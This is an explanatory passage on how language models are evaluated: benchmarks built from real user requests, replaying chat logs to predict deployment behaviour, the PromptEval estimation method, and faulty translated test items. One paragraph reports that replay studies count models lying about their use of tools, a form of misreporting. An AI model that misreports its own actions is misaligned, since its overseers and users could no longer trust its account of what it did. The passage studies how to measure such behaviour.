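No single benchmark has replaced WildBench. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used it alongside the second version of Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and the 2026 experiment with user simulators used WildBench as a stand-in for real use. Stanford CRFM's public testing framework, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, also includes WildBench, but HELM's leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

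Newer benchmarks have moved from testing chat to testing agents, which use tools and work on files. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) modelled its tasks on user logs, including vague requests and intentions spread over several messages. It found that these features severely lowered the performance of 57 models.

To build RealClawBench, Lv and colleagues started with 76,155 user sessions and kept 281 tasks for which they could rebuild the user's files and write a program to check the result. The mix of tasks stayed close to that of the original sessions, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks. But the researchers rewrote each request as a complete, standalone instruction, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how agents handle requests as users typed them.

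*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used users' original wording, without automatic checking. The researchers drew 200 sessions at random from their company's scientific agent service and took the first message of each, exactly as typed and with any attached files. They dropped sessions that any of the nine tested models could not complete, for instance because it refused, which left 178. Three language models served as judges. Their rankings of the tested models were fairly similar, though they differed on which model came first, and their scores differed in overall level. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two models reached the threshold for acceptable work.

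That disagreement is a serious problem for a weighted estimate, which depends on the absolute scores. It is less serious for a register gap, which is the difference between the scores for two wordings. If a judge marks everything a point too low, subtracting one score from the other removes the error.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with its own logs can use a representative sample of conversations instead of estimating shares. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes such a method. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply and has a new model write another. It then counts unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools, and compares the predicted rate with the rate observed after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted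 as 15. The largest errors were about tenfold, and the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders do not have these logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could replace them, using about 100,000 conversations and five OpenAI models. The predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the actual rates on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. Predictions were far worse for agentic behaviour, which WildChat hardly contains.

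An estimate within a factor of three of the true rate is useful for rare behaviour, where rates differ by factors of thousands. It would be useless for accuracy, because it could not distinguish a model that gets 10% of answers wrong from one that gets 30% wrong. To isolate the effect of wording, the company would also have to replay the conversations with users' messages rewritten in standard English.

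### Estimating many wordings from few runs

Testing a model in three registers only triples the number of prompts to run, but a study might have 100 rewrites of each question. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents PromptEval, a method that estimates a model's score for every wording after testing only a small share of the combinations of question and wording.

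Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $j$ correctly in wording $i$, and 0 otherwise. The method first selects combinations so that each wording and each item appears about equally often. It then fits a model from educational testing, the Rasch model, to the results:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how easy wording $i$ is for the model under test, and $\beta_j$ is how difficult item $j$ is. If $\theta_i=1$, the chance of a right answer is 73% on an item with difficulty 0 and 27% on one with difficulty 2. Every result on an item helps to estimate its difficulty, whichever wording was used, so a wording that happened to be tested on hard items does not look worse than it is.

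Finally, the method fills each untested combination with its predicted probability. With $J$ items, of which the model has answered the set $T_i$ in wording $i$, the estimated score for that wording is

$$\hat S_i=\frac1J\Big(\sum_{j\in T_i}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\notin T_i}\hat P(Y_{ij}=1)\Big).$$

Sorting these scores gives the median and the low and high ends of the range. More elaborate versions also use the text of each wording, so that the estimate for one wording draws on the results for similar wordings.

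Polo and colleagues tested the method on 100 templates for MMLU, which varied the instructions and layout around the questions. It produced accurate estimates with only as many tests as two to four ordinary runs, instead of 100. Estimating the median took the fewest tests, and estimating the extremes took more. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart, but the differences were much smaller in scores averaged over all 57 subjects.

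The researchers suggest that the 5th percentile describes a user who has little experience writing prompts, but the templates did not resemble what such users write. The percentiles also give every template equal weight. Anyone who applies PromptEval to registers should use realistic rewrites and weight each one by its share of use.

The formula can also give wrong predictions because it assigns each wording a single value $\theta_i$ for all items. In the ReDial experiment, for example, dialect lowered GPT-4o's score far more on planning questions than on the others. A single value would hide that difference and give wrong predictions for both kinds of question. Fitting the formula separately to each kind of question would help, but it would require more runs.

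Related methods have since reduced the computation this kind of testing requires. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) predicts a model's full benchmark score from a subset of the items, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) speeds up the fitting.

### Checks on a rewritten test

A credible study of rewritten questions needs five checks.

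- Every rewrite must keep the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. Asking a model whether the text still entails the answer, as Truong and colleagues did, is a cheap first check. A stronger one is to give the rewritten question alone to people who can solve the original.
- People who use the register should rate its realism. They should see real messages and rewrites mixed together, without labels.
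- The baseline should include a rewrite in standard English by the same writer or model, at about the same reading level as the original.
- Each version needs several runs, including the original.
- Marking should depend on meaning, and the marker should not know which wording produced the reply.

A model used as a judge also needs to be checked. When Polo and colleagues gave a judge the same replies with 100 versions of its instructions, its ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of the versions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how to separate the effects of wording from real differences in quality by paraphrasing the judge's instructions and adding typing errors to them. At a minimum, people should mark a random sample of the replies in each register and compare their marks with the judge's.

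### Fixing faulty items first

Some researchers consider natural variation in wording a lesser problem than faulty test items. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 benchmarks used for Icelandic. Three of the researchers labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

Benchmarks that nobody had checked after machine translation did worst. None of the three reviewers found a valid item in a sample of 250 from the Icelandic HellaSwag. Two public leaderboards use different machine translations of ARC's science questions. In one, 37% of the sampled items were severely flawed and only 20% were valid. In the other, 7% were severely flawed and 55% were valid. Even so, the second translation changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his work on milk. WinoGrande, which people had translated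 and adapted, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

The researchers accept that real questions contain errors and that a model can often answer them anyway. For question-answering benchmarks, they are more concerned about mismatched questions and answers, such as a question about the capital of Bolivia paired with an answer about Kim Jong-Un.

Faulty items can lower a score far more than wording does, which supports dealing with them first. Suppose a share $f$ of the items is so faulty that a model never gets a mark for them in any wording. A true score $s$ then appears as $(1-f)s$, and a true gap $g$ between registers appears as $(1-f)g$. If $f$ is 20%, a model that deserves 90% scores 72%, a loss of 18 points, while a 5-point register gap shrinks to 4 points.

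However, the share of flawed items may overstate the damage. A model can often understand a clumsy translation, and the label for severe flaws covered both bad translations and wrong answers. The researchers knew which benchmarks were machine-translated when they judged them, and they agreed poorly on some, including HellaSwag. They did not measure whether the flaws changed any model's rank. English benchmarks that people wrote and checked probably contain fewer flaws.

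Even so, evaluators should check the original items before rewriting them, because a careful rewrite of the Bolivia question in a casual register would still have the wrong answer. Having a few people read a random sample of 200 questions takes little work.
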